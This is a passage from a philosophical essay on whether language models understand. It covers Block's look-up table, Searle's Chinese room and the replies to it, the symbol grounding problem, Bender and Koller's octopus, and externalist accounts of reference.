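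The judge must also be sure that the system is answering on its own. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Block similarly describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Shieber claims only that Block's objection to the Turing test fails, and he leaves open whether others succeed. His proof rules out a complete table of replies but doesn't show what the machine has instead.

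### Is the table really unintelligent?

McDermott questions the nearly universal assumption that Block's machine would have no intelligence. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled Aunt Bertha so well that it had her beliefs. The test lasts an hour, so the program can receive only a finite number of different inputs. Programmers already use optimising compilers, which rewrite a program to run faster without changing what it does. A compiler with unlimited space could work out the Aunt Bertha program's reply to each possible first message, and replace the computation with that reply. It could then do the same for every possible second message, and so on. Eventually only Block's table would remain, a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that". The program's behaviour would never change, and no single step seems to remove its intelligence, so McDermott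 concludes that we can't simply assume the table has none.

A series of small steps can remove something even if no single step does, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. A more serious problem with McDermott's argument is that, to work out the replies in advance, the compiler has in effect to run the Aunt Bertha program on every possible conversation. If that program thinks, it did its thinking then, and the table records the results. McDermott rules out a table that actors have filled by acting out every conversation, because the judge would only be hearing from the actors after a delay. It is hard to see why a thinking program should be treated differently from an actor. The compiler's rules are mindless, as he points out, but he assumes that the program it runs is not.

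McDermott's other, more useful argument is that a tree of all possible conversations only describes what a machine does. Any computer that runs for an hour has such a tree, however clever its program is. We could therefore list a language model's replies in a table, even though the model contains no such table. To learn whether a system is trivial, we have to find out how it gets from one point in the tree to the next. The fact that a system's possible replies could be listed in a table doesn't prove that it is stupid, but the argument also supports Block's view that the inner process is what matters.

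The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine is unintelligent but disagrees about why. He argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, so the example supports a form of behaviourism. One could develop this by saying that the machine recites rather than converses. But the words on the screen are the same in both cases. They count as a recitation because somebody fixed them before the judge typed anything, which is a fact about how the replies came about. Ben-Yami therefore needs a notion of behaviour broad enough to include such facts, and the broader that notion gets, the less his position differs from Block's.

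### Language models and smaller tables

Language models are far too small to be Block's machine. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even if each reply took up only one bit, a complete table of that size could cover no more than log₂(1.6 × 10^13), or about 44, bits of input from the judge. That is about nine words, whereas language models can respond sensibly to documents of many thousands of words.

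Ruling out a universe-sized table barely changes the doctor's odds, because she never gave any weight to the idea that one was advising her. The alternatives that matter are smaller, and Block suggested one himself. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as they do might manage with a modest number of stored conversations and "a bag of tricks".

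McDermott replies that nobody has ever produced such a bag of tricks, and that the tricks would stop being trivial long before they were good enough. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and asks about it later. A complete table needs a separate set of branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program that can store the name and insert it later needs only one set. That saves a great many branches, but it is ordinary programming. McDermott thinks that building a program with enough of these devices to pass a serious test would mean solving the hard problems of artificial intelligence rather than avoiding them.

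A language model must save an enormous amount of space, which it can do only by exploiting regularities. Some are regularities in the subject, such as which diseases cause which symptoms, and others are regularities in the wording, such as which phrases tend to appear together in case reports. Both kinds save space and would often lead to the same answer. So a model's small size shows that it generalises from what it has stored, but not that it does so by grasping how the parts of the subject are related.

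*Representation in large language models* (2025) considers the view that a model answers from a look-up table learned from its training text. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, so success on new cases counts against this view. The paper finds the view highly implausible in the cases it discusses, but warns that we often can't tell whether a test appeared in a model's training text, and that success doesn't necessarily show what kind of processing produced it.

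A more careful sceptic says that models memorise a great deal and apply it to new questions using shallow rules of thumb. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) responds with research on a network that learned modular addition, where numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock (so 9 + 5 = 2). The network first memorised its training examples, then learned a general method, and finally removed what it had memorised. This shows that training can take a network beyond memorisation, at least when the subject has a compact rule. Facts about rare diseases follow no such rule, and a model may well have general methods for some subjects and memorised fragments for others. Controlled tests can measure how much a model relies on shortcuts.

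In a discussion at Daily Nous, Maudlin calls the objection that a table of stored answers would be impossibly large "true but beside the point", because the table was only meant to show that an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour. He thinks language models show how small such a system can be.

That assumes language models are unintelligent, which the table doesn't support. We call the table unintelligent because we know it only retrieves sentences. A language model isn't such a table, so Maudlin needs a separate reason to call the model unintelligent. His point about the model's origin may justify a low prior probability that it is intelligent, but it doesn't justify his word "prove".

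Block gives a possibly better example of a small unintelligent system. He imagines a computer that uses a complete theory of your neurons to calculate what you would say. It wouldn't need a table whose size explodes, and Block suggests that it arguably wouldn't be thinking, only working out what a thinker would do. But this is much less obvious than the claim that the table is unintelligent. Block later told Shieber that a closely related claim, about a robot that works from a description of your psychology, was too strong.

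Showing that a program is too small to be a complete table of answers also doesn't show that it is intelligent, because it could be neither a table nor a mind. To deny that a program is intelligent, Maudlin needs a reason that doesn't depend on how much the program has stored. John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known attempt to provide one.

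## The Chinese room and the replies to it

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, however well the program performs and however little it stores. His example was software that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but people answer that he didn't, because they know how restaurants work. Schank's program could answer too, because it contained a "script" of what usually happens in a restaurant.

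Some researchers concluded that such a machine literally understands the story, and that its program explains how people understand it. Searle called this position strong AI. It holds that a computer with the right program has a mind in the same sense that people do. He did not object to weak AI, which treats programs only as useful tools for studying the mind.

### Inside the room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. They call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the rules a program. He follows the rules and hands back Chinese symbols, which they call answers. He doesn't know what they call any of these things, and the symbols are only squiggles to him. Eventually the programmers get so good at writing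 rules, and he gets so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The same people also give him stories and questions in English, and he answthose as any English speaker would. From outside, the two sets of answers are equally good. But he answers the English questions because he knows what the words mean, and he answers the Chinese ones by matching shapes. He has everything a computer gets from the program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. So, he argued, a computer doesn't understand Chinese just by running the program either.

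The English questions also help Searle answer the objection that "understand" is a vague word. He agreed that understanding comes in degrees, since he read French less well than English, and German less well still. But he claimed that the computer had no understanding at all, whereas he partly understood German.

Others had already imagined people doing a computer's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions Turing's "paper machine" of 1948, a chess program that a person could carry out by hand without knowing chess. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to one another, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

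The encyclopedia puts Searle's argument in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Many of the replies accept that the man in the room understands nothing, and deny that this settles whether anything else does.

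### The formal version

Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, restated the argument in terms of syntax, the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics, what the symbols mean:

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
4. So running a program neither amounts to having a mind nor guarantees one.

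The first premise is that a program consists of formal rules. In Turing's early theory of computers, a typical rule might be to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. The rule doesn't specify what the marks stand for or what the machine is made of. Searle said one could in principle build a computer from old beer cans, wires and windmills. The second premise is that thoughts are about things. Someone thinking about the last election has words running through their head, but the thought concerns the election because they attach meanings to those words.

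Feser's comparison of AI with stage magic depended on the third premise. Searle said that the Chinese room demonstrates this premise, and he also called it a logical truth. To show that denying it leads to absurdity, he imagined getting bored in the room and deciding to treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone watching through the window treats them as predictions about the stock market. He asked which meaning the shuffling of symbols would produce if it produced any.

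This is a good question, but something about a machine might still answer it. An interpretation that fits one exchange will probably not fit all the others that the rules could produce, unless someone contrives it to. Even if several interpretations did fit, that would show only that the pattern of symbols doesn't determine their meaning. Something else, such as the symbols' connections to the world, might determine it.

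The philosopher David Chalmers objected to the argument's form with a parody that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The mistake is to confuse the written recipe with the baking. Similarly, a running program, unlike a written one, is a physical process with physical effects. Searle could answer that a recipe specifies flour and an oven, whereas a program can run on anything. That is true, but a program does specify how the states of the machine must depend on one another. The formal argument can't establish whether meaning depends on that organisation, which the program supplies, or on the material, which it doesn't.

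Searle denied only that running a program could be what makes a machine think. He didn't rule out thinking computers, because a brain can count as a computer on some descriptions, and brains think. He also left open whether someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon.

### The man and the system

According to the best-known objection, the systems reply, the man in the room is like a computer's central processor. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and baskets of symbols does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and the symbols, do every calculation in his head, and work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system wouldn't either.

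This answer assumes that a person must share in any understanding inside them. In an objection reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most people who catch one couldn't solve those equations. Something inside Searle might likewise understand Chinese even though he didn't.

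Searle considered the suggestion that he would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that they wouldn't be remotely alike, because the English subsystem would know that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one would know only that one squiggle follows another. But that is what Searle himself would know about the Chinese symbols while following the rules, and his critics claim that the Chinese subsystem might know more than he does.

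Searle also complained that defenders of the systems reply had no reason to believe in a Chinese-understanding subsystem except that it passed the Turing test, when the dispute was over whether passing the test shows understanding. He was right that the systems reply gives no independent evidence that the system understands. But because he was offering a refutation, he had to rule out the possibility that it does, and his critics only had to show that he hadn't.

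Another version, the virtual-mind reply, says that the running program might create a new mind that is neither the man nor the whole system. Similarly, a games console can run two characters with different personalities, and neither character is the console. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole developed this idea by considering questions the system would have to answer to pass for a native speaker, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't describe Searle's height or breakfast. The same program could even answer Korean questions as a different person, with different memories, who denies knowing any Chinese. If anyone understands the Chinese questions, it isn't Searle, so his failure to understand them isn't evidence that no one does.

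Tim Maudlin, who now denies that good output alone could persuade him that a machine is intelligent, similarly wrote in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to rule out separate minds existing at the same time. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose found it very implausible that someone carrying out a procedure could produce a disembodied understanding that had no effect on his own consciousness. It does sound implausible, but that is not enough for the decisive refutation Searle wanted.

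But Cole's questions don't show that a second mind exists. A character in a novel also has a height and eats breakfast, and nobody thinks the character understands anything. The virtual-mind reply undermines the inference from the man's ignorance, but we still need another way to find out whether the character who answers in Chinese is more than a fiction.

### Robots, water pipes and other people

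Defenders of the robot reply would put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols were connected to things such as hamburgers as well as to other symbols. Searle said that this concedes his main point, because it adds something to the program. He also thought the addition wouldn't produce understanding. Even if some of the symbols reaching the man in the room came from a camera, and some of those he sent out moved the robot's legs, he wouldn't know this, and the symbols would still mean nothing to him.

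Searle was right that anyone who says a program needs a body or a camera has given up strong AI as he defined it, though they can still hope to build a machine that understands. His second answer is weaker, because the symbols can be connected to what the camera sees without the man knowing about the camera, just as a nerve cell can be connected to an eye without knowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a little man in the robot's head might be the wrong kind of causal link, but other kinds could still be right.

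The brain-simulator reply changes the program instead, so that it reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. Its proponents argue that if the speaker understands, the machine must too. Searle responded by replacing the symbols with water pipes. The man now opens and closes valves, each connection stands for a synapse in the speaker's brain, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand, and that it would be absurd to say the two together did.

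The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in the original room, Searle could report that he didn't understand Chinese, but with the pipes he was relying on a feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. People might have the same feeling about nerve cells if they didn't already know what brains can do.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, tested that feeling by imagining surgeons who replace a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the cells did. The person goes on talking as before. Pylyshyn wrote that, on Searle's view, the person would eventually stop meaning anything by their words, although nobody listening could tell. This resembles McDermott's compiler story but is a better argument, because the surgeons preserve how the parts affect one another and change only what they are made of. Searle could accept the strange result, but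 he would have to explain why the cells' chemistry matters so much when the chips affect the rest of the brain in the same way.

The other-minds reply, like Turing's answer to Jefferson, says that if we judge other people's understanding by their behaviour, we should judge a computer's the same way. Searle dismissed this briefly, saying that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. His answer is fair if the aim is to refute the constitutive claim, but it doesn't help the doctor with a perplexing case, who is asking how she could know.

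### The luminous room and the slow clerk

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but thought his argument failed. They objected that his third premise, that syntax isn't enough for semantics, is almost the same as his conclusion. The researchers he was criticising believed that the right arrangement of syntax, with the right connections to inputs and outputs, would produce everything found in human thought, so he couldn't refute them by assuming that syntax isn't enough.

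To show how such a premise can mislead, they imagined a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that light is essentially luminous, and that forces alone aren't enough for luminance. As proof, he has a man wave a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this should produce electromagnetic waves and therefore light, but the room stays dark.

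We now know the critic is wrong. The waving magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is about 10^15 times too low to see. In the 1860s, the only way to settle the matter was to study light and electromagnetism further. Churchland and Churchland thought the same about meaning, which they believed people understood too poorly to rely on how things seemed in the room.

Searle replied that the cases aren't alike. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects that scientists could discover, whereas the 0s and 1s of a program can only bring about the next step. The Churchlands could appeal to the physics of the hardware, but then they would no longer be defending strong AI.

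This reply shows that the luminous room is no evidence for machine understanding, but the Churchlands were using it to object to Searle's certainty. He was too quick to say that there was nothing left to learn about symbols. We can know the rule for each step of a computation and still not know what billions of those steps achieve together.

Daniel Dennett recalls in Edge's *Intuition Pumps* that he coined the term "intuition pump" to criticize the Chinese room, which he considered a story that prompts an intuition rather than a proper argument. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) also argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what matters in time to act on it won't survive. Searle's clerk, who shuffles papers by hand, would be far too slow to do this.

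Simple arithmetic shows just how slow. Suppose the clerk has to do the work of a language model that uses a trillion parameters, with roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of them every time it produces a token. At one operation a second, without sleep, a single token would take him:

2 × 10^12 seconds ≈ 63,000 years

A reply of 100 tokens would take more than six million years to produce. When we picture a man with a rulebook and conclude that nothing in the room understands, we are picturing something that barely resembles the process we are supposed to judge.

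Maudlin argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even extreme slowness doesn't rule out thinking. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. This seems right, and it limits Dennett's objection, which gives us a reason to distrust the intuition that the room understands nothing, but no reason to adopt the opposite intuition.

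### Causal powers and simulation

If programs don't produce understanding, something else in people must. Searle held that the brain's biology causes mental states, much as the stomach digests food. One kind of thirst, for example, arises when a substance called angiotensin II makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. He argued that anything else that produced a mind would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's, just as an electric engine needs as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast.

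Searle thought a computer model of the brain would lack these powers because it copies only the form of what the brain does. He compared it to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves no one wet, and a simulation of lactation, which produces no milk. He also accused believers in strong AI of a hidden dualism because they treated the mind as separate from any particular physical material, even though many of them attacked dualism in print.

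Churchland and Churchland asked which of the brain's causal powers Searle meant, since an artificial mind surely needn't copy a rotting brain's power to smell bad. They pointed out that Carver Mead's team at the California Institute of Technology had built an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea (the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals). The chips contained no neurochemicals, but they responded to real light and sound, and their output was strikingly similar to that of the natural organs. The Churchlands admitted that the artificial retina didn't see anything. But it showed that some of the nervous system's work can go on without its chemistry.

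Searle never identified which of the brain's causal powers produce understanding. He called it an empirical question whether other materials could have them, like whether photosynthesis could work with a different chemistry. That is a reasonable position about the brain, but it gives us no way to tell whether a particular machine has them.

The comparison with rainstorms also doesn't apply to every simulation. An artificial heart pumps real blood, and a chess program can really beat you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a principle from Chalmers that a simulation of something is also an instance of it if being that thing depends only on how the parts are organised. Wetness depends on more than organisation, but whether the same is true of understanding depends on which account of understanding we accept. Understanding looks more like playing chess if it is an ability, but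 it may be more like being wet if it requires experience, unless experience also depends only on organisation.

The encyclopedia raises one more difficulty for Searle. Natural selection acts on what animals do. If a system without understanding could do everything that one with understanding does, selection couldn't have favoured understanding, and it is unclear why we have it. I don't think this is a serious problem for him. Evolution had to work with living cells, and if the brain tissue that produces intelligent behaviour also produces understanding, selection for intelligent behaviour would have given us both.

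### When nobody writes the rules

In 1980 it was natural to imagine that somebody had written the room's rulebook, but the rules a language model uses to pick its next word come from training. Kim (2026), in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that this removes much of the room's force. The trolley problem, in which someone must choose between one life and five, depends on the structure of the situation, so it would be just as hard with a self-driving car. The Chinese room depends much more on a picture of how a machine works.

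According to Kim, that picture contains two assumptions. The first is that someone wrote the rules in advance, and that the symbols have only the relations the rules specify, so "mountain" is no closer to "river" than to any other word. The second is that the system has no access to its own processing. It makes no difference to the man whether a question is about emotions or geography. Kim cites research on the internals of language models suggesting that training places related concepts near one another, and that some of the models' reports about their internal states depend on those states.

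Kim therefore divides understanding into three dimensions: how far a system's internal structure reflects the structure of the world, how far it can model its own states, and whether it has experiences. The man in the room has experiences but scores close to zero on the other two dimensions for Chinese. A language model may have some of the first two, but nobody knows whether it has experiences. This makes the man a poor stand-in for the model. Kim doesn't claim to have refuted Searle or to have shown that language models understand.

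Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* goes further and declares the classic argument dead. The essay explains a model's map of meanings with a simple graph of animals, on which the first number stands for how deadly an animal is and the second for how fast. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The distance between two animals shows how much they have in common:

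- rattlesnake to scorpion: √((8 − 5)² + (3 − 2)²) ≈ 3.2
- rattlesnake to tiger: √((8 − 10)² + (3 − 10)²) ≈ 7.3

A language model learns a map with thousands of dimensions, on which "shoe" is close to "boot" and far from "tree". Searle's rulebook has no such map. Nonzero concludes that language models have semantics as well as syntax. It adds that a model connected to a camera can recognise an apple, which links the word to the fruit.

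Searle had already answered an early version of this. In 1980 he allowed his opponents any formal program they liked, and in 1990 he extended the argument to neural networks. He imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of one unit in a network. Together they produce good Chinese answers, but none of them understands a word of Chinese. Churchland and Churchland replied that a fair simulation of a brain would need about 10^14 people, more than 10,000 times the Earth's population, and that no neuron in their own brains understood English either. They also argued that the Chinese room argument doesn't apply to networks, because networks transform patterns of activity instead of applying rules to symbols.

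On this last point, Searle has the stronger argument. A clerk with enough time could do every multiplication and addition in a language model by hand. He could look up (8, 3) and (5, 2) and work out a distance of 3.2 without knowing that either pair had anything to do with an animal. Knowing that the numbers came from training wouldn't help him. They normally stay fixed while a model is answering, as the rules in the room did. Anyone who was convinced in 1980 that syntax isn't enough for semantics can say that the map only relates symbols to other symbols, and that a camera only supplies more symbols.

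But the clerk's ignorance settles the matter only if the system can't understand anything the clerk doesn't, and Searle never established that. In 1980, he could complain that his critics' only reason for crediting the system with understanding was its output. If understanding consists at least partly in having an inner model of a subject, the learned map gives them another reason, because it reflects how things in the world are related, and researchers can investigate it. So Kim's modest conclusion holds up better than Nonzero's. The picture of a man with a rulebook is somewhat less persuasive than it was, but the premise about syntax and semantics is as disputed as before.

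Some defenders of the Chinese room argument would now base it on consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that even a robot whose symbols were properly connected to the world might lack the *feeling* of understanding. By 2010 Searle too was describing his argument as one about consciousness, which his 1980 paper mentions only in passing. This version is harder to answer, because nobody knows how to detect such a feeling in a machine. It also changes the question for anyone who thinks that understanding is possible without consciousness.

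### What the room leaves open

Searle accepted that behaviour is evidence. One group of critics combined the earlier replies and imagined a robot with a simulated human brain that behaved indistinguishably from a person. Searle agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit this robot with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. If his argument is sound, it refutes the constitutive claim that producing the right output by running the right program is all there is to understanding, but it does not refute the evidential claim. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt made a similar distinction in 2002. They conceded that Searle had refuted the thesis that any program that passes the Turing test *must* understand, but denied that he had refuted the thesis that some programs do.

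Like Block's table, the Chinese room is meant to show that a system can give apt answers without understanding, but the doctor can't learn from it how likely that is.

Searle added that we would stop crediting the robot with a mind as soon as we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. If he was right, the doctor should ignore a language model's fluency, because she already knows that it runs on a computer. But his argument doesn't establish this, because it shows at most that the program isn't enough for understanding. A machine that runs the program also has physical properties and connections to the world, and one of these might supply what the program lacks. In 1990 Searle admitted that there was no *logical* reason why a computer couldn't give off consciousness the way it gives off heat. He thought the idea was scientifically out of the question, but said the Chinese room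 wasn't meant to refute it.

Nothing a machine does could count against Searle's argument, because he already assumes that the man in the room answers as well as a native speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ChatGPT can explain what a hamburger is, and how a hamburger differs from the word "hamburger", which was Searle's own example of something the man wouldn't know. Searle could have replied that the rulebook would produce the same explanation. The philosopher Paul Thagard has claimed that self-driving cars refute the argument, but Searle had already considered a robot that could do far more than drive.

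This isn't a flaw in itself, since Block's argument has the same feature. But it means sceptics can't cite a language model's blunders in support of Searle, because the man in his room never makes any. The argument depends entirely on its premises, above all the third, which Churchland and Churchland thought already carried 90% of the weight of the conclusion. To test that premise, we would need to know how words get their meaning. If they get it from connections to the things they are about, a language model may need more than its program, and we would have to ask whether it can get what it needs from text.

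## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find only definitions made of other Chinese words, and nothing to connect those words to actual horses or rivers. Harnad (1990) used this example in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* to ask how symbols could mean something to the system that handles them, and not just to the people who read its output. Grounding is the connection between words and the things they are about, and Harnad's problem is how a system could acquire it from symbols alone.

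Harnad described two versions of the task. An adult who already speaks another language would find it very hard but perhaps not hopeless. Codebreakers could decipher ancient scripts because they already had a language and knew what the world was like. A learner with no first language has nothing to match the symbols to. Harnad thought this version was impossible, and closer to the position of a computer that only manipulates symbols.

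In his proposed solution, a system would first form internal copies of the shapes that objects cast on the eye, which would let it tell two horses apart. It would then learn which features reliably distinguish horses from donkeys and everything else, and attach the name "horse" to those features. Once it had learned some names this way, it could learn others from descriptions. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is without seeing one. A dictionary can therefore teach meanings, provided that some of its words get their meaning from outside it.

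Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the features. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, his argument was aimed only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, so it doesn't apply to language models without changes. But a network that learns only from text still lacks the sensory part of Harnad's design. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad says that ChatGPT has no direct sensorimotor grounding to connect its words to what they refer to.

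### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, however much text it sees. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across about something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair in which the expression can be used to convey the intent. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. A system that sees only text has the expressions but not the intents, like someone who has to fill in the missing column of a two-column table.

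They illustrated this with a story:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable.
2. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and never sees the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. It learns to predict B's replies and notices which words occur in similar contexts.
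3. The octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as if it were B.

Bender and Koller thought the octopus could probably manage small talk. A and B chat about their days mainly for company, so a reply only has to be consistent with the rest of the conversation.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't build one. But it may have noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "nails" and "mangos", and that B often replied to messages containing those words with "Cool idea, great job!" If the octopus sends the same reply, A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself.

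Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail here, since a useful answer depends on connecting the words to real objects and reasoning about them. GPT-2, a 2019 model, generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar question.

The octopus story supports two claims that are easily confused. The first is that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. The second is that the system wouldn't know what its words meant even while it was passing. The first claim looks much weaker than it did in 2020, because current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The octopus had overheard only two people, whereas language models learn from a vast amount of writing that includes accounts of bear attacks and instructions for making spears.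 Bender and Koller had already argued that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But a system can generalise instead of memorising, and a model far too small to hold a table of replies has to.

The claim about meaning could still be true even though the prediction failed. But anyone who holds that no answer about bears could be evidence against the claim can't also cite GPT-2's bad answer as evidence for it.

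Bender and Koller gave a second example that is easier to assess. In it, a model is trained on all the Java code published on GitHub, a site for sharing software, but is never shown what the programs do. They thought it would be ridiculous to expect this model to work out a program's output. Colleagues objected that published code includes unit tests, short checks that specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

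This extra condition seems unnecessary. Suppose a line of code states that add(2, 3) should equal 5. A model trained to predict the next token has to predict the 5, and the most reliable way to do this for thousands of such lines is to learn what "add" does. Nobody has to tell it that the line is a test. Ordinary prose contains similar pairs, such as the symptoms and biopsy results in a medical case report. Text therefore records a good deal about how things in the world depend on one another, although it can't show what a biopsy looks like.

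### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) coined the phrase that Rapaport used in his puzzle. They argued that a language model's text isn't based on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, and couldn't be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Readers find the text coherent because they are used to looking for the intentions behind words, as A did with the octopus.

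The models they had in mind were BERT and GPT-3. They had some evidence about systems of that generation, because researchers had shown that BERT's scores on certain comprehension tests collapsed once the tests no longer contained superficial cues. These results are little evidence about a model from 2026. The argument from training data is more general, but it depends on inferring what a system can't contain from what its developers trained it on. Keller and Eisenmann's comparison with evolution gives a reason to distrust this kind of inference, and researchers can look inside a network to investigate whether it contains a model of the world.

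*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Words and their histories

Some researchers reply that language models' words can be about the world even though the models have no contact with it. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask us to imagine ants at a picnic whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts us the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

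Luke knows of Peano only from one short, mistaken sentence, so his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. He has never met Peano and couldn't tell the two men apart. Yet his word "Peano" refers to Peano, because he picked it up from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head.

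Mandelkern and Linzen use two examples from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to argue that what a word refers to doesn't depend only on the speaker's beliefs. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they have said something false, so their word "beech" still refers to beeches. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". But our word refers to H₂O and theirs refers to XYZ, because those are the liquids that each community has been talking about.

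Bender and Koller treated a model's training data as form without meaning. On the externalist view, the data consist of words that people have used to talk about things, and a model may inherit those connections without knowing anything about them. Mandelkern and Linzen compare such a model to Izzy, an imagined person who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write normal messages, most of us would say that he could refer to the mathematician Peano, as other speakers can.

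Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. They think this depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, and belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't have even that implicit intention. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, who held that a speaker who borrows a name has to intend to keep its reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, for example, is no longer referring to the emperor.

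They also argue that nothing inside a model determines which meaning an ambiguous word has, because "bat" gets the same list of numbers whether the topic is animals or cricket. But the numbers are the same only at the first step of the computation, before attention takes the surrounding text into account.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that writes exactly the same sentences as we do but means wildly different things by them. A model trained on its writing would end up with the same parameters as a model trained on ours, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning. An externalist can accept this result. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, people on two planets have the same beliefs but refer to different liquids when they say "water". The argument shows that a model's internal state doesn't determine what its words refer to, but externalists think this is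 true of people as well.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) agrees that the training text already has meaning, but says that models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because humans have done all the grounding. This seems a fair description of externalism, which explains how a model's words could be connected to the world but does not credit the model with connecting them.

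### Meaning as a web of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question whether words get their meaning from connections to objects. "Justice" doesn't name an object. We understand "aphid-sized accordion", although there is no such thing. Even "postage stamp" is harder to tie to objects than it looks, since we could imagine stamps made of glass, stamps bigger than a house, or scented stamps for intelligent ants. These would be alike in that someone pays for one and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

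On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill give an example from physics:

f = m × a

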